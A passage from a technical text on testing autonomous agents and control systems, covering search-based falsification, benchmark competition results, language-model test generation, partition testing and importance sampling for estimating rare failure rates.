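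For example, suppose that sensor errors are independent and normally distributed. Compared with no error, one error of 4 standard deviations lowers a path's log-probability by 4²/2 = 8. Errors of 1.5 standard deviations at four successive steps lower it by 4 × 1.5²/2 = 4.5. If both paths end in a crash, the adversary ranks the run of small errors higher because it is about 33 times as likely (e^3.5). This ranking can be wrong if the model of the environment is inaccurate. The probability of a single path also doesn't give the failure rate, because many other paths may end in a crash.

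### How a search misses a violation

Any of these searches can spend its whole budget without finding a violation that exists. The log of the search often shows why.

The simplest problem is a flat score. In *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals*, Ernst and Fejlek (2024) give a requirement for the transmission that forbids this sequence: a speed above 50 in the first 10 seconds, first gear at some point in the next 10, and fourth gear at some point in the 10 after that. The gear can only be 1, 2, 3 or 4, so small changes to the pedals usually don't change the score. The search algorithm CMA-ES almost always stopped immediately because neighbouring situations all scored the same. A tester can recognise this problem from long runs of identical scores in the log.

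One remedy is for an engineer to guide the search. The competition tool ATheNA allows this by combining robustness with a second score that the engineer writes. For a requirement about shifts into first gear, its team wrote a score that steered the first three throttle settings toward 35%, 0% and 50%, and gave the ordinary robustness score no weight. They designed such scores by studying the model's internals, which a tester can't always do.

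A search can also get stuck in a local minimum, where the score is still positive but every small change raises it. Another of Ernst and Fejlek's requirements is that whenever the engine reaches 4,770 revolutions per minute, it must stay above 1,000 for the next second. They ran 50 CMA-ES searches from random inputs, with 2,500 runs each, and only 12 found a violation. When restarts finish at clearly different positive scores, most must have stopped in local minima.

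Scores can also mislead when a requirement combines signals of very different sizes. For example, one transmission rule is that if the engine speed stays below 3,000 for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. The score is the larger of two margins: the peak engine speed minus 3,000, and 35 minus the car's peak speed in those 4 seconds. Here are three imaginary runs.

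| Engine's peak | Car's peak speed in first 4 s | Engine margin | Speed margin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 | 10 | 400 | 25 | 400 |
| 3,400 | 34 | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| 3,100 | 2 | 100 | 33 | 100 |

The second car is almost fast enough to break the rule, but it scores no better than the first. The search ranks the third car, which hardly moves, as the best. Engine speed has masked road speed, which won't affect the score until the engine stays below 3,000. Until then, the search will keep slowing the engine.

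When a requirement joins two parts with "and", its score is the smaller of their margins, so the signal with small values tends to mask the one with large values. Ernst and Fejlek added a clause about road speed to their engine requirement. The old counterexample still violated the combined requirement, but the number of successful searches fell from 12 in 50 to none. A likely reason is that the speed margins are in the tens and the engine margins in the thousands, so the speed margin guided the search.

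A tester can detect masking by recording which part of the formula determined the score in each run. If it is always the same part, the others have had no influence on the search. Dividing each margin by the range of its signal helps reduce masking, but this requires knowing the ranges.

The competition tool ForeSee avoids the comparison. It selects one path through the formula, computes a margin only for the parts on that path, and checks whether the remaining parts are true or false. In Ernst and Fejlek's combined requirement, it could score the engine clause and only check whether the speed clause holds, so the speed margin could no longer obscure progress on the engine. Nobody knows in advance which paths will guide the search best, so ForeSee chooses among them with a tree search. It runs 10 generations of CMA-ES on a path, then returns more often to the paths that produced low scores,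 while still trying the others occasionally.

The way a tester describes the inputs can also make a violation impossible to find. If the throttle has only two control points, no search will find a failure that needs the driver to press, release and press again. Using many more control points allows such inputs, but it also makes the search space much larger, which can itself cause the search to fail. Aerts and colleagues allowed anything from 7 to 210 control points for the throttle. Each trial tried up to 40 different numbers of points, with up to 1,000 runs for each. When they picked the numbers at random, 28% of trials found a violation of one of the harder requirements. When a second annealing loop chose the numbers, using the lowest scores found so far, every trial found one. Only a narrow range of numbers led to failures for this model, so a tester who had fixed one number in advance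 could easily have chosen one outside that range.

It makes sense to start with few points. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018) describes an algorithm based on the observation that simple, coarse inputs usually break a typical requirement immediately or need only small changes to do so. The algorithm is therefore very likely to try all the coarse inputs before it refines any. If doubling the number of points noticeably reduces the lowest score, the first description of the input was too coarse.

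Finally, the checker may miss a violation because a trace recorded at intervals can omit a brief spike. It can also report a violation that didn't occur, when an event that must eventually happen does so only between two recorded moments. Khandait and colleagues could not confirm some of FalCAuN's counterexamples for this reason. FalCAuN samples the transmission only every 2 seconds, although it can also use the highest and lowest values in between, which removes the problem for simple formulas. Rerunning the lowest-scoring situations with a much smaller time step takes little computation and can reveal missed violations.

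### Searching for variety

If the score can mislead, a search can also reward situations for being unlike those already run. Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues (2017), in *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems*, divide the space of inputs into equal cells and measure coverage as

log(number of cells with at least one run) / log(number of cells).

The logarithms keep the number readable, but they also make the search look more thorough than it is. Ten factors with ten slices each give 10¹⁰ cells. A thousand runs, each in a different cell, give a coverage of 0.3, although they reach only one cell in ten million.

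The method divides the space into boxes to separate low scores from high ones. It then chooses boxes, giving equal weight to low scores and poor coverage, and draws new runs from cells that are still empty. After a while, it starts CMA-ES as a local search from the lowest-scoring points in different boxes. On an engine model with ten control points, this found a violation from all four random seeds within 3,000 seconds. CMA-ES alone found none in 5,000 seconds from any seed, because its score stopped falling, and random sampling of empty cells succeeded from two of the four. On the transmission, the combined method again succeeded from every seed, and CMA-ES alone succeeded from two.

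Adimoolam and colleagues also prove that their method will eventually find a violation if the score is continuous, the failure region has some width and the cells are small enough. With many factors, there are so many cells that finding a violation may take far more tests than anyone can run.

Different inputs often produce similar behaviour, so Ernst and Fejlek spread their runs over outputs. Their algorithm picks a random target, such as a speed of 90 at 12 seconds, and finds the past run that came closest to it. It then changes that run's inputs at random and runs the system again with the new inputs. A run that behaved unlike any other is closest to many possible targets, so the algorithm builds on unusual behaviour more often. The algorithm needs no robustness score, and the tester can check the same runs against many requirements.

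A search that sets a target at a single moment can miss violations. In a simple test system, one violation required the output to rise above 6 and fall below −6 in the same run. Searches with one target moment never found it, because they could reach each value in a separate run, but searches with two or three did. The final algorithm mixes searches with one, two and three target moments.

Ernst and Fejlek tried the new algorithm on 40 requirements for the transmission, with 10 searches for each. It succeeded in 385 of the 400 searches, compared with 237 for uniform random sampling. On the gear-sequence requirement that had stopped CMA-ES, it succeeded in 9 of 10 searches, and uniform sampling in none. Random sampling that favours simple inputs, with few changes and round values, also did well without spreading over outputs, succeeding in 359 of the 400 searches. On a model of five cars following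 one another, it did slightly better than the new algorithm, with 179 successes in 180 searches against 175.

A related approach from robot motion planning grows a tree of partial runs and extends the branches that reach new states. Elimelech and colleagues note that such planners look for the moment a safe run becomes unsafe, so they don't suit a requirement to complete a task, which every run violates until the task is done. Their own method searches over complete environments. Each step makes a local change to the environment, such as moving an obstacle, and re-simulates only the part of the run that the change affects.

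### Reading a search that found nothing

Suppose a search uses all of its 1,500 runs and every score is positive. The rule of three doesn't apply to the full set, because the runs were not independent draws. The search may have made 1,400 of them in one small region of the space. If it began with 100 independent random situations, those 100 support an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate for the distribution they came from, and the later runs don't lower this bound.

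If each restart of a search has a 24% chance of finding a violation, as CMA-ES did on Ernst and Fejlek's engine requirement, ten restarts will all miss it only about 6% of the time. But a tester who has found nothing doesn't know each restart's chance of success. After 50 failed restarts, the tester can use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that another restart from a random point would succeed less than 6% of the time. That low success rate doesn't show that the agent is safe. All 50 searches failed on the combined requirement, although the researchers already knew of a violation.

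Testers can directly measure what a search can find by planting faults. The tester breaks the agent in known ways, runs the same search with the same budget on each broken version, and reports the share of faults the search detected. For a driving agent, the tester could add a few lines of code that ignore the brake command when it is dark, the road is wet and the speed is above 45. The search must not have access to those lines.

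If a search finds 17 of 20 planted faults, its detection share is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from 62% to 97%. A tester who initially saw a 50% chance that the real agent contained a fault of this kind should lower that to about 13% if the search finds nothing in it. If the detection share were 30%, the tester should lower it only to about 41%.

This calculation works only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as real ones. A fault that gradually weakens the brakes also changes the score gradually, which guides the search, while the lines of code above leave the score unchanged until all three conditions hold. A tester should plant both kinds, in failure regions of different sizes, and report the share detected for each, because a single average would mostly reflect which faults were easiest to invent.

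Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, try to get a statistical statement from the search itself. Their algorithm divides the space into regions and fits a separate Gaussian process in each:

1. Start with the whole space as one region.
2. Run a few situations spread over each undecided region, fit the model, and add more runs where the expected improvement is highest.
3. For each region, compute the lowest and highest plausible scores, using the prediction minus and plus about two standard deviations at many points.
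4. If even the lowest plausible score is above zero, label the region as satisfying the requirement. If even the highest is below zero, label it as violating.
5. Cut every undecided region into equal parts along a randomly chosen factor, and return to step 2.
6. Keep sending some runs to the labelled regions, especially those where the model gives a negative score the most probability, and withdraw a label if the new results contradict it.
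7. Stop when every region has a label or is too small to cut, or when the budget is spent.

For example, if the lowest prediction in a region is 1.2 and the standard deviation there is 0.4, the lowest plausible score is about 0.4 and the region counts as satisfying. With a standard deviation of 0.8, the lowest plausible score would be about −0.4, and the algorithm would cut the region again. The algorithm then estimates what share of the space violates the requirement and maps where the violations are. Part-X can also label regions using another tool's runs instead of its own samples, so a tester can judge an ordinary search afterwards.

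The method assumes that the system is deterministic, that every factor has a fixed range, and that the score is continuous within small areas, though it may jump between them. The models in each region also have to fit the score well, because the labels depend on the models' standard deviations. The share of the space where the system fails equals its failure rate in use only if every situation is equally likely to occur.

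In the competition, Part-X estimated that between 0 and 0.07% of inputs would make the transmission violate its speed limit of 120. This estimate is believable because it is consistent with uniform random sampling, which found no violation in ten trials of 1,500 runs.

Another rule requires the car to stay in second gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. When the pedals could change only every 5 seconds, uniform sampling found a violation in all ten trials, after 74 runs on average. That average suggests that about 1.3% of situations violate the rule. Part-X also found violations in all ten trials, but its 95% interval for the share of situations that violate the rule was 0 to 0.

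Khandait and colleagues don't analyse these intervals. A plausible explanation is that the score for a gear rule is flat and then jumps, so the models underestimated the uncertainty in regions that contained scattered violations. A tester who uses Part-X can check for this by also running a few hundred uniformly random situations. If a larger share of these fail than the interval allows, the interval is wrong.

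## How many runs guided search needs compared with random sampling

The yearly falsification competition tests uniform random sampling on the same requirements as the guided tools, so their run counts can be compared directly. The guided tools need over 99% fewer runs on some requirements and no fewer on others.

### The 2026 competition

In 2026, Khandait and colleagues compared eight tools. The systems under test included the automatic transmission, an engine's fuel control, a neural network that positions a levitating magnet, a line of five cars, an F-16 fighter that must not hit the ground, a steam condenser, a pacemaker and five small artificial systems. Because most of the tools make random choices, each had ten trials per requirement, with at most 1,500 runs per trial. The teams ran them on their own computers and submitted the inputs they found. Khandait then replayed these inputs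 on a separate checker for the systems that the checker supported.

Three requirements for the transmission show how much the results vary. The speed limit (AT1 in the competition) requires the car to stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds. The engine limit (AT2) requires the engine to stay below 4,750 revolutions per minute for 10 seconds. The low-revs rule (AT6b) requires the car to stay below a speed of 50 for the first 8 seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds. Each cell in the table gives the number of successful trials out of ten, then the average number of runs in those trials.

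| Method | Speed limit | Engine limit | Low-revs rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 0 | 10, 7.6 runs | 10, 251 runs |
| ARIsTEO (surrogate) | 0 | 10, 17 runs | 0 |
| ATheNA (annealing, hand-written score) | 0 | 10, 179 runs | 8, 280 runs |
| CRLFal (reinforcement learning) | 10, 31 runs | 10, 21 runs | 10, 53 runs |
| FalCAuN (automata learning) | 10, 448 runs | 10, 128 runs | 0 |
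| FlexiFal (decision tree) | no result | 10, 64 runs | 10, 265 runs |
| ForeSee (tree search and CMA-ES) | 8, 473 runs | 7, 52 runs | 10, 252 runs |
| ConBO-LS (Bayesian optimisation) | 0 | 10, 9.7 runs | 9, 545 runs |

In ten trials totaling 15,000 independent draws, random sampling never found a profile that broke the speed limit. By the rule of three, fewer than 1 in 5,000 uniformly drawn profiles break it, so random sampling would need more than 5,000 runs on average to find one. CRLFal needed about 31, but three of the guided tools also failed in all ten trials.

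On the engine limit, random sampling needed fewer runs than any guided tool in the table. About one random profile in eight breaks this requirement, so a search can learn very little before it hits a violation by chance. ConBO-LS spends its first 100 runs on an initial sample of the space, so its 9.7 runs came before any guidance. Part-X, which Khandait and colleagues list separately, averaged 6.7 runs, but it also starts with a sample of 20. The differences between these three numbers could easily be due to chance, because an average over ten trials of random sampling is typically off by about a third.

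Random sampling found a violation of the low-revs rule in every trial, while two guided tools never found one. ForeSee also found a violation every time, but it needed as many runs as random sampling.

The 2026 results understate what guided search can do, because the strongest tool from 2025, FReaK, didn't enter. FReaK fits a linear model to a few runs and calculates which input would bring the model's output closest to a violation. According to Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, it succeeded in all ten trials on each of these three requirements, with averages of 4.8, 2.1 and 6.2 runs. It was the best tool of 2025 on 20 of the 21 requirements they examined. Random sampling is still worth trying first, since it found a violation in every trial for 12 of those 21 requirements, though it never found one for six others.

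### Why the numbers are hard to compare

The averages leave out failed trials. ForeSee broke the engine limit in seven trials, after 52 runs on average, but the other three trials used 1,500 runs each without success. With those included, it used about 695 runs per violation. Testers need this larger figure to estimate how long a tool will take.

The tools also searched different sets of inputs. In one half of the competition, each team chooses its own format for describing the pedals over time, and in the other half, all teams use a fixed format in which the pedals can change only every 5 seconds. The format can matter more than the search method. For example, one requirement is that after the car shifts into first gear, it must stay there for at least 2.5 seconds. Random sampling found a violation in one of ten trials in the free format, after 923 runs, but in all ten trials in the fixed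 format, after 20.5 runs on average. For the same rule about second gear, random sampling needed fewer runs in the free format, 4.1 compared with 74.

CRLFal and FlexiFal ran only in the fixed format, and their teams copied those results into the table for the free format. Random sampling in the fixed format is therefore a fairer baseline for them. It took 19 runs to break the engine limit and 472 to break the low-revs rule, and it never broke the speed limit. CRLFal needed almost 90% fewer runs than this baseline to break the low-revs rule, but no fewer to break the engine limit.

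Some tools had help from people who had studied the system. For the speed limit requirement, ATheNA's team wrote a score that rewards high throttle during the first 17 seconds and light braking during the first 25, which nearly describes the full-throttle drive that violates the requirement. Even with this hint, ATheNA failed in all ten trials. FlexiFal's team chose the size of its starting dataset by trial and error, looking for the smallest one that still led to a violation. FlexiFal's averages may not include the runs from the discarded attempts.

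ConBO-LS was at a disadvantage because it treats all ten transmission requirements as one combined requirement and had 1,500 runs for the whole set, while the other tools had 1,500 runs for each requirement. FalCAuN's average equals its median on every requirement it broke, which suggests that its ten trials were identical and so provide no more evidence than one trial.

Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner. The data support a large difference, such as the one between CRLFal and random sampling on the speed limit, but a twofold or threefold difference could come from any of these causes.

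### A language model that proposes the inputs

In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues reported a comparison of their language-model falsifier with the 2025 entries. They ranked the tools by number of successful trials and then by average number of runs. Their tool came first on 14 of the 21 requirements, including two ties, although they limited each trial to 100 runs to save money.

| Requirement | Language model | Best 2025 tool | Random sampling |
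|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 10, 1.0 runs | 10, 4.8 runs | 0 |
| Low-revs rule | 10, 4.7 runs | 10, 6.2 runs | 10, 251 runs |
| Five cars keep their distance | 10, 9.0 runs | 10, 111 runs | 7, 338 runs |
| Magnet settles in position | 1, 97 runs | 10, 2.0 runs | 10, 39 runs |
| First-gear rule | 0 | 10, 8.7 runs | 1, 923 runs |
| Steam condenser's pressure | 0 | 10, 45 runs | 0 |

The language model broke six requirements on the first run in every trial but never broke four others, including two gear rules with flat scores. The lower cap on runs can't explain the poor result for the magnet, because random sampling with 100 runs would succeed about 93% of the time.

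To see what information the model was using, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues removed information from the prompt. They used a smaller model for this and again ran ten trials of up to 100 runs. Each row below adds something to the row above it.

| Information in the prompt | Speed limit | Low-revs rule | A rule about gaps between five cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier inputs and their scores | 9, 25.2 runs | 5, 60.2 runs | 10, 12.0 runs |
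| Signal names and the formula | 10, 1.4 runs | 9, 50.7 runs | 5, 59.0 runs |
| Output values during each run | 10, 1.4 runs | 10, 14.2 runs | 4, 49.5 runs |
| The moment that determined the score | 10, 1.2 runs | 10, 9.3 runs | 7, 29.0 runs |

Names and the formula were enough for the speed limit, since the words "throttle" and "speed" suggest what to do. Breaking the low-revs rule requires a moderate throttle, and the model improved most on this rule when it was given the car's earlier responses. For the rule about gaps between cars, this extra information made the results worse. GLLMPro, the language-model tool in the 2026 competition, receives the scores of earlier runs but apparently no output values. It broke the low-revs rule in nine trials, after 317 runs on average, although it also used a different model and input format.

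Even when given only numbers and scores, the model found inputs that broke the speed limit in nine of ten trials, although random sampling had found none in 15,000 runs. This is probably because a language model readily tries extreme values, such as 100 for every throttle setting, and this violation occurs at extreme values. Uniform sampling almost never draws several extreme values at once.

Familiarity with these public benchmarks could explain part of the success, especially since *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) includes the ATheNA team's hints about which inputs come close to breaking each one. Removing the signal names doesn't fully hide the benchmark, because seven inputs ranging from 0 to 100 and three from 0 to 325 are a recognisable combination.

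But memory can't be the whole explanation. The first-gear rule is just as public, and a printed hint even gives the first three throttle settings, yet the model never broke it. One of the models also gave a short argument that breaking the speed limit needed high throttle and low brake, which requires no memory of the benchmark. A better test would rename the signals and change the ranges and limits, or use a system that can't have been in the model's training data. The five artificial systems that the competition added in 2025 would be more suitable because their signal names carry no physical meaning, but they exist only in the fixed format, and Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used the free one.

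### What a search can learn from a pass

Search contributed little to the first-run successes, because the model had no earlier results to learn from. A tester could have asked it for one input per requirement, put those inputs in a fixed suite and found the same violations.

The same is true of any search that learns only whether each run passed and stops at the first failure. Every result before that failure is a pass, so the rule for choosing the next situation always works from a history of passes. A tester could therefore apply the rule to an imaginary agent that never fails, list the situations it chooses, and run the real agent on that list. This would find a failure in the same number of runs as the search.

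This argument still holds if the agent's behaviour depends on chance, because a lucky pass looks like any other pass. It also holds if the search makes random choices, because the search is then equivalent to a list that the tester draws at random. Prior knowledge can make one list much better than another, but the tester can use it before the first run. The argument no longer holds if the checker sometimes reports a failure that didn't happen, because the search has to continue after the false alarm and its results are no longer all passes. Nor does it hold once a search has found a real failure and goes on to look for more.

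Until it finds its first failure, a search with a reliable checker can improve on a fixed list only if it receives more than a pass-or-fail verdict, such as a robustness score or a trace. On the gear rules, where the score provides little information, the best guided tools did only about twice as well as random sampling. In the fixed format, random sampling broke the first-gear rule after 20.5 runs and the fourth-gear rule after 48, while the best guided tools needed 10 and 23. GLLMPro needed 36 and 161, more than random sampling.

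### When scores do not help either

A graded score does not help guided search if every run gets the same score. In the earlier grid example, the transmission's score changed by at most L per unit of distance, and 9,765,625 runs put every situation within 0.1 of a tested one. If all those runs score 0.1 · L, the tester can rule out a violation.

Suppose a search uses fewer runs than the grid, and every run again scores 0.1 · L. Because the results are all identical, the search has in effect followed a fixed list. That list leaves at least one situation more than 0.1 away from everything tested, and the score there could fall below zero without changing faster than L allows. No search can therefore rule out a score below zero with fewer runs than the grid.

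Krieg (2026), in *Randomized versus deterministic optimization for convex and symmetric input classes*, gives a short proof of a more general result that goes back to Wasilkowski and Novak. When a function's highest or lowest value is estimated from n measurements and the class of possible functions is convex and symmetric, some deterministic method that chooses all its points in advance has at most twice the worst-case error of the best adaptive one. A class is convex if it contains the average of any two of its functions, and symmetric if it contains the upside-down version of each. The class of functions limited only in how fast they change meets both conditions.

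Most falsification tools make random choices, but Krieg notes that randomness doesn't help for many standard classes, including this one. It does help for some other symmetric classes. *On the power of adaption and randomization 2* (2026) reports that researchers have recently found cases where adaptive random methods do much better than random methods that fix their points in advance.

Adaptation can also help a lot when the tester knows something that breaks the symmetry. Suppose a score depends on one factor and has a single valley. This class of scores isn't symmetric, because turning a valley upside down makes a hill. After comparing two runs, the search can discard the part of the range beyond the run with the higher score, and each further run cuts what remains by about 38%. Twenty runs narrow the location of the lowest point to about one nine-thousandth of the range, compared with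 about a tenth for twenty evenly spaced runs.

The largest possible gain is still an open question. *Approximation of Functions* (2026) gives an example in which a method must reconstruct a sequence of numbers from some of its entries. If the method chooses all n entries in advance, its error shrinks roughly as 1/√n at best, while a simple adaptive method achieves about 1/n.

Real scores are rarely as hard to search as the worst case. Bouttier, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2020), in *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization*, studied a method that always runs the situation where, given L and the results so far, the score could be lowest. In the worst case, its error after n runs with d factors shrinks as n^(−1/d), the same rate as a grid's. With ten factors, halving the error takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many runs. If the lowest point lies in a smooth,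 rounded valley, it takes about 2⁵ = 32 times as many. If the score rises in a straight line in every direction from its lowest point, each halving takes a fixed number of extra runs.

These faster rates depend on how few situations score close to the minimum. A search can quickly rule out most of the space if most of it clearly scores higher, but it has to check everything that looks almost as low. Bouttier and colleagues also point out that without a limit on how fast the function changes, there is no way to tell when a search is close enough to the minimum to stop, because a narrow enough dip could always lie between the tested points.

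### Dividing the situations into classes

A tester can also try to improve on random sampling without a search, by dividing the situations into classes and testing some from each. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found that this helps less than most people expect. If class i has failure rate θᵢ and receives nᵢ runs, the probability of at least one failure is

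1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ · (1 − θ₂)^n₂ · …

They compared this with 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ, the probability of at least one failure in the same total number of random runs, n, when the overall failure rate is θ.

Suppose there are 50 equally common classes, the overall failure rate is 1%, and all the failures are in one class. That class then fails half the time, so one run in each class has a 50% chance of finding a failure. Fifty random runs have a 39.5% chance, which is 79% as high. With 100 classes and the same overall failure rate, the agent would always fail in the bad class, so one run per class would be certain to find a failure, while 100 random runs would have a 63% chance. When the overall failure rate is far below one in the number of classes, such as 1 in 10,000 with 50 classes, the two methods have almost the same chance of finding a failure.

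Hamlet and Taylor then varied a simulation by Duran and Ntafos in which classes differ in size and a few fail almost every time. Random testing was at least 80% as effective as testing by class in every variation. In one of the original cases, 32 random tests did as well as 25 tests, one from each class. Making the classes more uniform, so that nearly all members of a class passed or nearly all failed, made little difference.

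A larger advantage came from classes that were rare in use and had a high failure rate. Suppose a car fails half the time in a class of situations that makes up 1% of its driving, and never fails elsewhere. Five runs in that class have a 97% chance of finding a failure, while five runs drawn at random from all its driving have a 2.5% chance. But the tester has to suspect that class in advance. Hamlet and Taylor recommend extra tests for code that the least experienced programmer wrote, code that has failed before, and parts of the design that changed late. For a learned driving controller, the equivalent might be conditions that were rare in its training data.

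This agrees with the fixed-list argument, because the benefit comes from knowing where failures are likely. That knowledge goes out of date once the developers fix the failures.

### When choosing a test takes time

Comparing methods by their number of runs ignores the time they take to choose each run. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, calculated how much extra time a systematic method can take before random testing becomes more efficient. They assumed an ideal systematic method, which divides the inputs into classes whose members all pass or all fail and never tests the same class twice. Random testing sometimes repeats a class, but it spends no time on analysis.

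Suppose the inputs fall into 1,000 classes of equal size, and the tester wants to test 90% of the classes. The systematic method needs 900 tests, one per class. Each random test misses any given class with probability 0.999, so the expected share of classes still untested after n tests is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 10% after about 2,300 tests. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, the systematic method finishes first only if its tests take less than about 26 milliseconds each.

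Real classes differ in size, so Böhme and Paul derived a limit that applies however large or small they are. For a target share x, a systematic test may take at most about

1 / (e · x · (1 − x))

times as long as a random one, where e is about 2.718. With x = 0.9, this comes to 4.1, or 41 milliseconds. If the systematic tests take longer than that, random testing should reach the target first. If they take less, the systematic method may still lose, because the limit is a loose one. At a target of 99%, the formula allows 37 times as long, but in Böhme and Paul's simulations the break-even point was never above 7. They call x the degree of confidence, but it is a share of inputs and has nothing to do with the 95% in the rule of three.

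When failures are rare, systematic testing can be worth using even if each test takes much longer. When Böhme and Paul simulated a few huge classes and many tiny ones, 10,000 random tests found fewer than 3 of the 20 errors. The systematic method could take 100 times as long per test and still find as many in the same time. They therefore suggest starting with random tests and switching once the expected time to reach a new class exceeds the time one systematic test takes. If the classes are equal in size and a systematic test takes five times as long as a random one, the switch comes when random testing has reached 80% of the classes.

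Böhme and Paul exclude searches that stop at one failing input, so their limit doesn't apply directly to falsification. To compare falsification methods, a tester can multiply each method's expected number of runs by the time per run. In Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' main experiments, each step on the transmission took about 82 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. With a faster model, a step took 4.4 seconds including the simulation, so the simulation alone takes less than that. Random sampling would break the engine limit in about half a minute at most, before the slower model had proposed its first input. To break the speed limit, random sampling needs more than 5,000 runs, which would take over eight minutes even at a tenth of a second each. The slower model would finish in 82 seconds.

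## Finding and counting rare failures when a run only passes or fails

A search for failures runs the agent mostly in situations that look dangerous, so finding 10 failures in 400 runs does not show that the agent fails 2.5% of the time. Correcting the figure requires knowing how likely the search was to pick each situation, and for most search methods nobody can calculate that.

Importance sampling avoids this problem because the tester samples dangerous situations with known probabilities and can then correct for how often they occur in use. It needs no robustness score, so it also works for agents whose runs only pass or fail.

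### Weighting the failures

Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in ordinary use, and f*(x) the probability that the agent fails there. The failure rate is

P_fail = Σ p(x) · f*(x).

Let q be another distribution, which favours dangerous situations. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

P_fail = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f*(x).

This is an average over q. The tester can therefore draw n situations from q, run the agent once in each, and compute

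P̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · Cᵢ, where w(x) = p(x)/q(x),

and Cᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. This estimate is right on average for any q that can produce every situation in which the agent might fail in use.

Suppose 1% of a delivery robot's runs are on wet ramps, and it tips over in 1% of those runs and never anywhere else. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 30,000 ordinary runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If every run is on a wet ramp, about 300 are enough. Wet ramps are then 100 times as common in the test as in use, so each failure is given a weight of 0.01 when estimating the overall failure rate. Three failures in 300 test runs give a failure rate of 1% on wet ramps and an estimated 0.01% overall.

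Estimating the failure rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, which means 960,000 ordinary runs or 9,600 on wet ramps, the same hundredfold reduction. But the tester has to know how common wet ramps are. If they make up 2% of situations and the tester assumes 1%, the estimate will be half the true rate.

### When the tester overlooks a danger

Suppose the robot also tips over half the time when a dog runs in front of it, which happens in one situation in 1,000 and never on a wet ramp. Dogs then cause five times as many failures as ramps, and the true failure rate is 6 in 10,000. A tester who runs only wet ramps will keep estimating the rate at about 1 in 10,000, and more runs will make this wrong estimate look more precise.

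The usual safeguard is to draw part of the test from ordinary use. If a coin toss decides whether each situation comes from ordinary use or from the wet ramps, no failure can have a weight above 2, and the estimate is again right on average. The estimate from a single test can still be badly wrong. In 600 runs, there is an 86% chance that no failure involves a dog, and the estimate is then about 1 in 10,000. One failure with a dog adds 2/600, which raises the estimate to about 34 in 10,000, almost six times the true rate.

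Importance sampling therefore needs few runs to measure the risk from known dangers, but it does little to put an upper bound on the risk from unknown ones. About 300 of the 600 runs came from ordinary use. Even if none of those fails, causes that the tester hasn't thought of could still cause failures at a rate of up to 1%.

Testers often check whether a few failures carry most of the total weight, because that would suggest q is a poor choice. But Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that this check can look good even when the sample misses a whole part of the failure region. The check covers only the failures in the sample, so it can't reveal the large weights of those that were missed.

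Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, showed that samples tuned to one definition of failure can give poor estimates for another. They used a small language model that writes children's stories. Two existing methods had tuned their sampling to stories that scored at least 5 on a toxicity classifier, and both estimated the probability of such stories well. The researchers then lowered the threshold to 3 and reused the samples. The true probability was now 2.9 in 10,000, but the two methods gave 1.1 and 1.2 in 10,000, because they had rarely sampled stories that scored between 3 and 5.

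### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

It is much harder to guess which joint angles will make a trained humanoid fall over than to guess that a robot could slip on a wet ramp. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found a way to use the agent's own training to learn which angles cause falls.

The agent's final version failed too rarely to provide enough examples to learn from. In the median case, the simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 runs, and its whole training had taken fewer than 300,000. Earlier versions had fallen far more often. For each run, the training log recorded the initial condition, how far training had progressed, how much random noise had been added to the agent's actions, and whether the run failed. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure. They left out records from the beginning of training,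 when the agent failed very often.

For the humanoid, the network compared each starting pose with its 32 nearest neighbours in the log. It gave higher failure probabilities to poses unlike any in the log, which reduced the chance of overlooking an unfamiliar danger.

To search for a failure, the tester draws 1,000 tracks for the driving agent, or 10,000 poses for the humanoid, from the ordinary distribution. The predictor scores them all, which takes almost no compute, and the tester runs the agent only on the highest-scoring one. If the agent passes, the tester draws a new set and repeats the process. Passes don't affect how later cases are chosen, so the search is equivalent to a list drawn at random before testing, and its whole advantage comes from the training log.

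| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, random sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, random sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The search figures are medians over five agents. The estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. Finding a humanoid failure took 77 hours on average with random sampling and 6 minutes with the predictor, plus 70 minutes to train it.

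### How often to run each situation

For the estimates, Uesato and colleagues needed a distribution q that would make P̂ as accurate as possible. They proved that the best choice is

q(x) proportional to p(x) · √f*(x).

The variance of P̂ depends on q only through the average of (w · C)², which equals Σ p(x)² · f*(x)/q(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at least (Σ p(x) · √f*(x))². The two are equal when q follows the rule above, so that rule minimizes the variance.

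Sampling in proportion to f* itself, rather than its square root, puts too many runs in the riskiest situations. Suppose half of all situations fail 1 time in 100 and the other half 1 time in 10,000. Sampling in proportion to f* puts 99% of the runs in the riskier half. The few failures found in the other half then carry a weight of about 50 each, and the estimate varies exactly as much as with ordinary sampling. The square-root rule puts 91% of the runs in the riskier half and needs about 40% fewer runs than either method for the same accuracy.

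In practice the tester has only a prediction f(x), and uses it as follows:

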